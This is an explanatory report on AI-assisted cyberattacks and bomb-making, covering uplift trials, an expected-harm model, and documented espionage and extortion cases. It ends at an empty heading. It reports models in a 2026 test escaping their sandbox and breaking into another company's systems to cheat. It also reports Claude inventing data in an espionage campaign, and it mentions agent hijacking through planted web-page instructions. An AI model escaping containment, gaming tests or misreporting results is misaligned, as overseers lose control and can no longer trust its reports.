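# AI-assisted cyberattacks and bomb-making: the misuse risks of capable but not superhuman AI

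## What counts as misuse of capable but not superhuman AI?

A person misuses artificial intelligence (AI) when they deliberately use it to cause harm. People have used AI systems to break into computer networks, steal data and extort money, and some have consulted them while planning bombings. In these cases the person chose the harmful goal, and the AI system supplied skill or labour that the attacker would otherwise have had to learn, buy or do without. None of these systems was a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, including strategy.

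### The basic terms

Most of these systems are built around a language model, a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and produces new text in response to what a user types. Claude, from the US company Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT models are well-known examples. A language model on its own can explain, translate and write computer code, but a person has to act on the result. An agent is an AI system that can act on the result directly. It carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line, a text window where programmers type instructions for a computer. "Scaffolding" is the software that connects the model to its tools, keeps its records and links its steps together.

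The owner of a bicycle shop that sells online might ask an AI agent to look for security weaknesses in the shop's website, and the agent might find one and propose a fix. A thief might then ask the same agent nearly the same thing in order to steal customers' card details. The agent may do almost identical work for both, but the thief's request is misuse rather than ordinary security testing because the thief intends to steal and has no permission to test the site. The wording of the request may not reveal either fact.

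A capability with both legitimate and harmful uses, such as security testing or chemistry, is "dual use". The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* attributes a step change in cyber capabilities to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two models from 2026, and describes how officials are exploring the use of such models to defend public-sector networks.

A safeguard is a measure meant to keep people from using an AI developer's system for harm. The developer of the shop owner's agent might train the model to refuse requests that look like theft, or add a classifier, a separate program that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. The developer might also monitor accounts and ban the thief. Dual use complicates all of these measures, because a strict safeguard blocks the owner's legitimate requests as well as the thief's harmful ones.

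Most of these measures do not apply to open-weight models. The developer of such a model has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so anyone, including a criminal, can download it and run it on their own machine, where the developer cannot monitor its use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model more easily than those of a closed one, and that nobody can recall the weights after release. The benefits it lists are that researchers can inspect these models and people with little money can adapt them.

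Misuse differs from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of those responsible for it without a human attacker directing it. An example would be the owner's agent breaking into the web-hosting company's servers to finish the job when told only to check the shop's site. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies guide by Carter Musheno, an intern there, describes a similar incident from July 2026. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Musheno argues more broadly that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, that is, without departing from what its developers and users intend. For example,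 a model that helps a thief on request is doing what its user wants.

Whether an incident counts as misuse does not depend on how much the AI does alone. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), AI carried out or coordinated the work, while humans chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. These operations still count as misuse. It is also misuse when an attacker hijacks someone else's agent by planting instructions in a web page, because the agent is then working toward the attacker's goal. A programmer who unknowingly publishes faulty AI-written code has not misused AI, even if a criminal later exploits the fault.

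### Where misuse sits among the risks of AI

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing the field has to a common reference work. Governments commissioned the series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

| Category | What the report places there | In the bicycle shop |
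|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Criminal content such as scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | A thief uses the agent to steal card details |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable output, loss of control | The agent's repair leaves the site open, or the agent breaks into another company's servers |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs and on human autonomy | The technician who used to maintain the site loses the work |

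AI-assisted cyberattacks and bomb-making both belong in the first category, misuse. Cyberattacks have their own chapter. No chapter covers bombs made with conventional explosives, and the closest one deals with biological and chemical weapons. Bomb-making still fits the glossary's definition of malicious use, which covers any intentional use of an AI system to cause harm. Anthropic uses different categories and lists "conventional weapons development" beside cyber operations and biological misuse. Its list also includes distillation, which means training one model on another's output to copy part of its ability. A company's count of "misuse" can therefore include conduct that has little to do with hacking or violence.

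Two of the report's terms can have different meanings elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for severe scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that exceeds its instructions until an engineer stops it doesn't meet that definition, but CSIS applies the term to the Hugging Face break-in. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks from highly capable models, not the gradual social changes in the table.

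The report covers only work published before December 2025. At that time, nobody had reported a cyberattack that AI carried out autonomously from start to finish, and the report judged that AI systems could not yet do this. Its classification has held up better than its judgements of capability.

### An early statement of the concern

Concern about AI misuse predates the systems that now prompt it. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) reported the conclusions of a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford and of the research that followed. The 26 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI. They defined malicious use loosely, as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", and excluded accidents and indirect effects such as mass unemployment. They also wrote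 that AI is "dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is", and doubted that researchers could simply avoid producing work that someone might use to cause harm.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, mainly forecast that AI would expand existing threats. As AI systems became cheap to run and easy to copy, more people would be able to carry out a given attack, they could do so more often, and more targets would be worth the effort. One example was spear phishing, in which an attacker sends fraudulent messages tailored to a particular victim. This takes skilled research, and the report suggested that an attacker might one day not even need to speak the victim's language.

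The 2018 work's examples of attacks with explosives involve drones, driverless vehicles and robots that deliver a bomb, and it uses a self-aiming rifle to illustrate how a person with little skill might gain a skilled person's abilities. None of its examples involves a chatbot that answers a would-be bomber's questions. This is understandable, since even when ChatGPT launched in 2022, according to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems could not reliably write working software. The work is best read as a historical forecast, and its general argument has held up better than its examples of physical attack.

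### What "capable but not superhuman" means in December 2026

"Not superhuman" no longer describes everything AI can do. In 2025 leading systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and as of December 2026 the best models exceed human experts in parts of mathematics. CSIS describes AI that finds and exploits software flaws faster and on a larger scale than teams of human experts can.

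The most recent evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model can attack without harming anyone. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI built a company network without planting a way in, had its security design reviewed, and switched off the models' cyber safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke through in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, according to AISI's blog post on the test.

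Other results show the limits of current models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, had the slightly earlier GPT-6 Astra attack real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the challenges graded "Hard", up from 17% for its predecessor, and none of those graded "Elite". A model reaches "Critical", the highest of OpenAI's capability thresholds, if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Even a model that clearly had would be extraordinary in only one field, which falls far short of superintelligence.

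"Capable but not superhuman" therefore describes the ability an attack required, not a limit on AI in general. The best support for this reading is Anthropic's account of the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says lone criminals and a state espionage operator ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. A human team could therefore have done the same work.

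Anthropic is reporting on its own products, from usage records that the public cannot inspect, and it selected the cases as the most notable it had found. The cases support the conclusion that serious attacks went ahead without the strongest models, Fable and Mythos, but they don't show that attackers had no use for those models. Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce what the two models will do in harmful cyber tasks, so some attackers may have tried them and given up.

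A test from spring 2026 gives a rough idea of the gap between the tiers. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the testers estimated would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. The simulated network also had no active defenders. A model that stalls halfway when working alone can still be very useful to a criminal who knows how to restart it.

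The tiers also change over time. On the cyber tasks AISI tracks, open-weight models trailed the leading ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and the gap was narrower in later measurements. Those measurements predate the jump in capability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI does not assume that open-weight models will match it. If they do, abilities that companies now restrict with safeguards will be available in downloadable models.

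Speed complicates the phrase "not superhuman", because an AI agent may finish in hours what takes a professional days. In that sense it is already superhuman, as a pocket calculator is. But the known attacks required only the kinds of skill that some group of people already has.

### Why cyberattacks and bombs belong together

Cyberattacks and bomb-making are much older than modern AI. The Gunpowder Plot, an attempt to blow up the English Parliament, dates from 1605, and the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted thousands of computers in 1988. Both activities take skills that few people have, and most people who have them, such as security engineers and chemists, have no wish to use them this way. Lack of skill has held back many would-be attackers, and AI could weaken that constraint. "Uplift" is how much more an attacker can do with AI than with other available means, such as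 search engines, manuals or accomplices.

CSIS compares an attacker to someone climbing a ladder toward a gate. The rungs are expertise, money, materials, tools and access, and AI can add some of the missing ones. The gate's height represents how hard the harmful act is for that attacker, not how bad the result would be. Musheno applies the comparison to hacking, biology and nuclear weapons, but it also suits bombs and shows how they differ from cyberattacks. An AI agent can do much of a cyberattack by itself because the attack takes place entirely on computers, whereas a bomb needs physical materials and a person to handle them, neither of which a language model can provide.

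A cyberattack also has recognised stages. The attacker studies the target, gains entry, spreads through the network, and then steals or damages data. The leaflet *What you can do to combat cyber attacks* divides most attacks into survey, delivery, breach and affect, and the UK government's *Common Cyber Attacks* also starts with survey and delivery. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* gives a more detailed list that separates finding a weakness from preparing the attack and adds keeping access once inside. Bengio and colleagues found that AI can help at several of these stages, and Anthropic has since described an espionage group that used AI at every stage of its operations.

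## How can AI that is no better than an expert make attacks more likely or more harmful?

AI that is no better than an expert can still help attackers, because most would-be attackers are not experts and cannot easily hire one. The amount it helps, called uplift, depends on what the attacker could have done without it. A thief who doesn't know how to break into a bicycle shop's website may gain a great deal from an agent that works at a professional's level, while one who already knows how gains little except time. The unskilled thief gains less if a ready-made tool for the job is already on sale, because they could have bought that instead.

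### Measuring uplift

AI companies use the same comparison in their safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold, "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", and criticises the company for not specifying how much uplift counts as material.

Researchers usually measure uplift with a controlled trial in which one group has AI and another has only other resources. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares four groups on computer-based biology tasks: novices with AI, novices without it, human experts, and AI models working alone. Testing the models alone can show whether novices improve on the AI's results or make them worse.

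The largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work found little benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves procedures used in virology. All of them could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off. In the chatbot group, 5.2% completed the core procedures, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, which is not a meaningful difference. The chatbot group tended to get further before failing. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

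*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 40 people had eight hours to look for weaknesses in a test network that they had permission to attack. The researchers paired participants by experience and gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Participants with AI reported an average of 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without it, and 13 of the 20 reached the internal network, compared with 3 of 20. The agent working alone produced 22 findings but never reached the internal network, and the highest individual score went to someone working without AI. An AI system that falls short of the best humans and gets stuck alone can therefore still help many people get further than they would without it.

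The trials can't establish that AI helps with computer work but not with physical work, because the hacking study used a newer model and a much shorter task. Current models are also far stronger than those of mid-2025, so the laboratory trial is better evidence of a gap between knowing how to do something and being able to do it than of how much AI would help today.

Estimates of uplift also depend on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) compares against attackers who use little or no AI, which captures the effect of AI as a whole. A company deciding whether to release a new model might instead ask how much more criminals could do with it than with the models they can already download. A model that looks dangerous on the first comparison could look nearly harmless on the second.

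### The forms that help takes

Much of what an attacker needs to know is public but scattered across manuals, forums and news reports. A chatbot can save the attacker time by collecting and organizing it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US government's audit office (GAO), describes covert tests in which chatbots turned public information into attack plans within hours rather than weeks or months.

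A chatbot can also answer follow-up questions, which a manual cannot. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries about this more than about any single fact a model might reveal. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compares it to technical support, because a model might guide an ordinary person through a long process and work out what went wrong each time something fails. The laboratory trial gives some reason for doubt, since participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot, and the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks. Follow-up help is useful to an attacker only if the answers are right or the attacker can tell when they are wrong.

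AI can also replace hired labour. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes a criminal economy in which specialists already rent out attack tools and access to compromised computers, so their customers need little skill of their own. An attacker who can hand such work to an AI agent has fewer people to pay, and fewer who might inform the police. Anthropic has reported cases of lone criminals running campaigns that once needed many skilled people, which suggests that some attackers already do this. But Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion, up to January 2026, of using agents to run criminal servers or turn stolen assets into cash on the underground forums they studied.

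Finally, AI can work on many targets at once. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) argues that agents don't have to be better than people at a task to be useful, as long as they excel in speed, scale, scope or sophistication. A mediocre fraudulent email that reaches 10,000 people may earn more than an excellent one that reaches ten. Most of the disruption that Hughes and colleagues did find came from reaching many people at once, through networks of automated social media accounts and the opening messages of frauds.

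### What AI leaves to the attacker

Help from AI is not decisive if the attacker lacks something other than knowledge. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, treats this as the central issue for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026). He recalls an experiment in which two physicists designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature alone. Obtaining the nuclear material would have been much harder. A conventional bomb needs nothing so rare, but its maker still has to acquire physical materials, and many governments regulate the sale of explosives precursors, ordinary chemical products that can be turned into an explosive.

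Physical skill is another limit. A person can follow a correct explanation badly, and with explosives or toxic chemicals a mistake may injure the attacker before anyone else. A chatbot can explain the work and comment on pictures of it, but the person still has to do it. In the laboratory trial, 60% of the chatbot group uploaded images for the models to analyse, but few completed the core procedures. In a cyberattack, by contrast, an AI agent can read an error message and try again without anyone's help.

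An attacker also needs the nerve to hurt people and to risk prison or death. AI doesn't supply this directly, but it may affect whether someone attacks as well as how. Threat assessment specialists, who try to identify people planning violence, told Mother Jones (2026) that chatbots can accelerate violent thinking and planning, and that technical information from a chatbot gives such people "a feeling of power". These are professional impressions rather than measurements, and OpenAI and other companies deny that their products cause harm.

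Using a chatbot can make an attack easier or harder to keep secret. Someone who asks a chatbot doesn't have to ask a knowledgeable acquaintance, who might refuse or call the police. But a hosted chatbot leaves a record with the company that runs it. An open-weight model on the attacker's own computer avoids that record, but a shopkeeper could still notice the attacker's purchases, and family could notice a change in behaviour.

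### Schneier's argument about skill and training

The security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks AI removes a protection that societies have long relied on without noticing. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, he observes that skill and ability used to be almost the same thing. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. They were partly boasting, but whatever they could really do depended on their skill. Schneier contrasts them with "script kiddies", who understood little about computers but could carry out attacks with tools that others had written. As these tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier thinks AI is widening the gap between skill and ability much faster.

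Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know how to destroy bridges, yet they very rarely use this knowledge to cause harm. Schneier argues that this is because the long training that gives people these skills also "instills a moral and ethical code". People who get the ability from a machine skip that training, and they often don't belong to a professional community whose rules would restrain them.

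Schneier argues that training changes people, but Amodei reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that those who complete it were less likely to attack in the first place. In Amodei's account, people with the ability to carry out a mass killing tend to have a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, so few of them have a motive to do it. AI could change this by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of a trained scientist.

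Research on terrorism fits neither explanation well. In *Engineers of Jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog found that graduates in science, engineering and medicine were strongly over-represented in Islamist movements in the Muslim world, and that engineers were also over-represented among graduates in violent Islamist groups in Western countries. If professional training reliably instilled restraint, these graduates would be under-represented. The groups did not simply recruit engineers to build bombs. Gambetta and Hertog told Good Authority in an interview that engineers were no more likely than other graduates to fill technical roles. They attribute the pattern partly to frustrated career hopes and partly to personality traits. Engineers were not over-represented in Saudi Arabia, where they had good job prospects. This fits Amodei's point about having a lot to lose better than Schneier's point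 about ethics.

The finding concerns the share of militants who are engineers and doesn't show that engineers are dangerous. The share of engineers who become militants remains tiny, as it does in every profession. But the low rate in every profession also weakens Schneier's evidence, since murderous engineers might be rare simply because murderers are rare.

Spreading expert knowledge can make attacks more likely even if professional ethics don't restrain experts. In an invented example, a country has 100 million people, of whom one in 100,000 wants to carry out a serious attack and one in 1,000 knows how. If skill and motive are unrelated, 1,000 people want to attack and about one of them knows how. If half the population had that knowledge, about 500 people would have both the motive and the knowledge. This assumes that lack of knowledge was what held the other 999 back.

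### When ignorance is not the obstacle

Expert-level AI may not lead to many more attacks, because few people want to do serious harm, and those who do may give up, fail to get materials, or tell someone who reports them. Amodei says the best objection to his own view is a version of this argument, that a process lasting months may require more patience than most disturbed individuals have, even with an AI system guiding them. He replies that this is flimsy protection, because a motive for mass killing "only has to materialize once" and ideologically motivated terrorists are often patient.

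The reply is persuasive for the biological attacks that Amodei mainly has in mind, which might kill millions, but less so for conventional bombs. One additional bombing would be terrible, but its scale is limited, so the number of people who attempt one and the share who succeed matter much more.

Hughes and colleagues provide some direct evidence on whether ignorance was the obstacle to cybercrime. They examined a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, spanning over 15 years, and found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. Beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts they already had, while people who could already program gained more. Newcomers valued the forums for company and identity as much as for knowledge. Use of Claude for programming spread after January 2026, but beginners still complained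 that they couldn't get anything useful out of it.

This counts against the simplest version of Schneier's argument, in which AI turns large numbers of unskilled people into hackers. It counts less against a version in which moderately skilled people become much more productive, and the hacking trial supports that version. The forum evidence also leaves out organised crime groups and government hackers, and someone with a profitable new method has little reason to describe it in public.

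### A simple model of expected harm

A short formula helps to separate these claims:

**expected harm = people with intent × share who try × share who succeed × harm per success**

"Expected" means the average over many possible years, not a prediction for any one of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula, which multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The paper calls a rise in the probability of success "efficacy uplift" and a rise in the number of attacks "volume uplift".

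Every number in the following table is invented. The digital example is online theft and the physical one is bombing.

| Invented figures for one year | Digital, no AI | Digital, with AI | Physical, no AI | Physical, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with intent | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Share who try | 10% | 15% | 10% | 12% |
| Share of those who succeed | 5% | 10% | 10% | 12.5% |
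| Harm per success | $20,000 | $60,000 | 5 people injured | 5 people injured |
| **Expected harm** | **$1 million** | **$9 million** | **5 people injured** | **7.5 people injured** |

Suppose that without AI, 1,000 people attempt a digital theft and 50 succeed, each taking $1,000 from each of 20 victims. With AI, 1,500 people try and 150 succeed, each taking the same amount from each of 60 victims. The number of attempts rises by half, the success rate doubles, and the number of victims per successful thief triples. Together, these increases multiply the total stolen by nine, from $1 million to $9 million.

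The total harm from bombings rises by half because AI makes a few more people try and a few more succeed. The harm per success doesn't change, since each bomb needs its own materials, its own place and someone to put it there. But once a cyberattack works against one victim, the attacker can often repeat it against thousands of others for little more than the cost of computing time. This comparison covers only the growth in harm. Injuries and financial losses can't be measured in the same unit, and a smaller percentage increase in bombings may well be the worse outcome.

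Because the factors multiply, a small change in one can cancel a small change in another. Suppose AI raises the success rate of bombers from 10% to 12.5%, as in the table, but the share who try falls from 10% to 8% because police find some plotters through their chatbot records. Eight people then try and one succeeds, so the expected harm is five injuries, the same as without AI. Something similar may be happening in online fraud. Forum users told one another that the flood of automated messages was making potential victims more suspicious, which would lower the response rate and offset part of the gain from sending more messages.

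Real attackers also face limits that the digital example ignores. Murray and colleagues modelled nine attack scenarios and found that no single factor explained most of the change across them. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because, they suggest, more attempts bring a greater risk of detection and require more infrastructure. Estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of late 2025. These results are tentative because language models playing the part of experts supplied most of the estimates. Human experts also assessed one scenario, and they expected a much larger increase. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

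The factors can also affect one another. If AI attracts less capable people who would not otherwise have tried, the average success rate may fall while total harm grows. For example, 1,000 attempts with a 5% success rate result in 50 successful attacks, while 3,000 attempts with a 3% success rate result in 90.

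## How has AI been used in real cyberattacks?

Attackers first used AI mainly to write code and messages. By late 2025, some were using it to carry out most of the hands-on work of an attack. Most of what is known about this change comes from AI companies, which can see what a customer asked for and what the model did. They usually can't see the victim's network, so they may not know how much damage an attack did or whether the victim paid a ransom. Security companies can study a break-in but often can't tell how much of it an AI system did. The best-supported cases are the few that both kinds of company have reported.

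### AI as an assistant

In March 2025, attackers were copying and pasting from chatbots to try to write phishing messages and malware (harmful software). Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, describes this in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. After Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs on a user's computer, attackers used it to produce code faster.

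OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) similarly describes people who used ChatGPT to help develop malware, including programs that steal passwords or control a computer remotely. OpenAI linked them to Russian-speaking criminal groups because they had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. They used ChatGPT as a programming assistant and still had to break into computers themselves.

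Another OpenAI case has some outside support. The company banned a cluster of accounts whose users wrote in Chinese, wanted help with phishing and small programs, and were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry. OpenAI (2025) found that their activity overlapped with that of groups already known to the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. At least one account's email address had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. This evidence helps to confirm who the users were, but it doesn't show how much ChatGPT helped them.

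OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded from cases like these that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new methods around it, and that they gained speed but no new offensive abilities. OpenAI had by then disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including those behind scams and covert propaganda as well as hacking. Anthropic had already published a case that fitted OpenAI's conclusion less well.

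### The data-extortion case of August 2025

The main case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) is a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and then threatened to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic says the operation "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. That wording leaves open how many of the 17 suffered serious harm.

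Claude Code both advised the criminal and carried out parts of the attacks itself. It looked for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal break into networks and spread through them, and sorted the stolen files. It also analysed victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note for each victim. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000, but occasionally higher. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

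The criminal set the goal, gave the agent standing instructions about preferred methods, and misled it about the purpose of the work. It is less clear how much the criminal decided after that. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. Three months later, when reporting a more autonomous case, the company wrote that humans were still directing the earlier operation. Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude proposed most steps and the criminal approved them. But the change of emphasis shows that people use words like "autonomous" loosely, which makes comparisons between cases uncertain.

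Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this type of activity and shared technical information with partners. It did not explain how it found the operation.

Anthropic also reported that people with few technical skills had used Claude to develop ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, found that beginners on underground forums got little from AI coding tools. Both findings can be true if such successes are rare, because a company's investigators look for successful cases, while most beginners on a forum may never succeed.

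### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

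The group had built software that let several copies of Claude work on different targets at once. Claude studied the targets, found weaknesses, gained entry, spread through networks, and collected and sorted data. It also kept records so that the work could resume after a break or pass to another person. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of the attacks.

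People chose the targets and made the main decisions. They approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further into its systems, and the final choice of data to take. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and analysing a database, and the human review took five to 20 minutes.

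The 80 to 90% figure is an estimate based on the speed, number and pattern of requests to Claude. At its busiest, the group's system sent several requests per second, far more than a person could type. This is good evidence that software was driving Claude, but the percentage leaves out the work of building that software. Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part and took a lot of human effort. He estimated that without AI the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people. By his account, AI gave the attackers a large benefit by letting a capable group do more with fewer people, but the campaign was far from fully automated.

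Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The need for checking also limited who could have run such a campaign in 2025, because someone who couldn't tell a real password from an invented one, or a secret document from a public one, would have wasted much of the time that AI saved.

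The activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent ten days investigating, banned accounts as it found them, informed the authorities and notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. Klein gave CyberScoop several reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence on their own, but Klein said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose.

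### Doubts about the November 2025 report

Many security researchers were unconvinced. Their most practical complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations can use to check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were standard and that existing tools could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs. That may have helped those organisations, but it didn't let the public verify the report.

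Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated. The attackers used ordinary open-source security tools, many of which already automate parts of an attack. Anthropic's 80 to 90% figure measures AI's share of the work, so it doesn't show how much of that work the tools could have done without Claude.

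Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get results from AI models that nobody else could. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeats his remarks. Later evidence has weakened this objection more than Easterly's. AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 showed that long automated attacks are possible. But the test used a newer and stronger model, and it can't confirm what an earlier Claude did in September 2025.

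Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report a marketing stunt. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator that he was being played by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning that AI companies were using fear to obtain rules that would favour them. Neither side's motives show whether the report is accurate. Anthropic benefits when people believe that its models are powerful and its investigators skilled, but it also had reasons not to advertise that spies had used its product against governments, and LeCun worked for a competitor.

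Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, agreed that AI had given the attackers speed and scale but found their choice of Claude odd. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group that wanted secrecy would be more likely to build its own system than to use an American company's closely monitored one. She suggested that the attackers might have wanted attention. No direct evidence supports this, and a simpler possibility is that Claude was the best tool available and the group accepted the risk.

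MITRE has since added the campaign to its widely used public catalogue of attack methods. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* attributes it to a "likely China nexus" group, which is slightly more cautious than Anthropic's wording. The entry relies on existing public accounts, so it isn't independent confirmation. No victim has published enough detail to establish how much of the work Claude did. The campaign probably took place much as Anthropic described it, but Anthropic is the only source for the estimate of AI's share of the work.

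### Russian-linked espionage in 2026

In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic answered part of the criticism by publishing indicators of compromise for several cases. It also gave more detail about what attackers achieved, but didn't say what first revealed any of the three operations discussed here.

The most extensive was an espionage operation that Anthropic links to the Russian state. Its targets included ministries, embassies, defence bodies and think tanks, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, as well as companies that make military drones. Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations that the group planned to attack, scouted or attacked, whether or not it broke in. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* therefore overstates the campaign's success by saying it "hit" more than 20. Anthropic reports that the group stole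 email from at least eight organisations. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

AI helped to study targets, gain entry, keep access and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware, and altered the malware when it was detected. The human operators chose each target and stepped in mainly to revise the agents' instructions. They spent less of their effort approving individual steps than the operators in the 2025 espionage campaign did, and more of it maintaining the system that carried out those steps.

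This case has the best outside support. Among other methods, the group took control of guest Wi-Fi systems at hotels and sent guests to fake pages designed to steal their accounts or install malware. Microsoft (2026) described the same method in July, two months before Anthropic's report, and attributed it to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft observed the attackers using AI to support "a significant portion of these operations". The security company ReliaQuest had reported part of the activity about a week earlier.

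The companies each saw a different part of the same operation. ReliaQuest saw the attackers targeting people at hotels and conference centres, and judged that they wanted business travellers' accounts. Anthropic saw the group's planning, and reported that the group was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft found explanatory notes in one of the malicious programs, which suggested that an AI system had helped to write it.

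Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with its investigation, so its account isn't fully independent. But Microsoft also drew on its own observations of affected networks, and it would have had little reason to attribute the campaign to Russia on Anthropic's word alone. The evidence is strong that the hotel campaign took place and that the attackers used AI, and fairly strong that they worked for the Russian state. Microsoft's account doesn't confirm Anthropic's list of targets or its description of how much the agents did by themselves.

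### Extortion and activism in 2026

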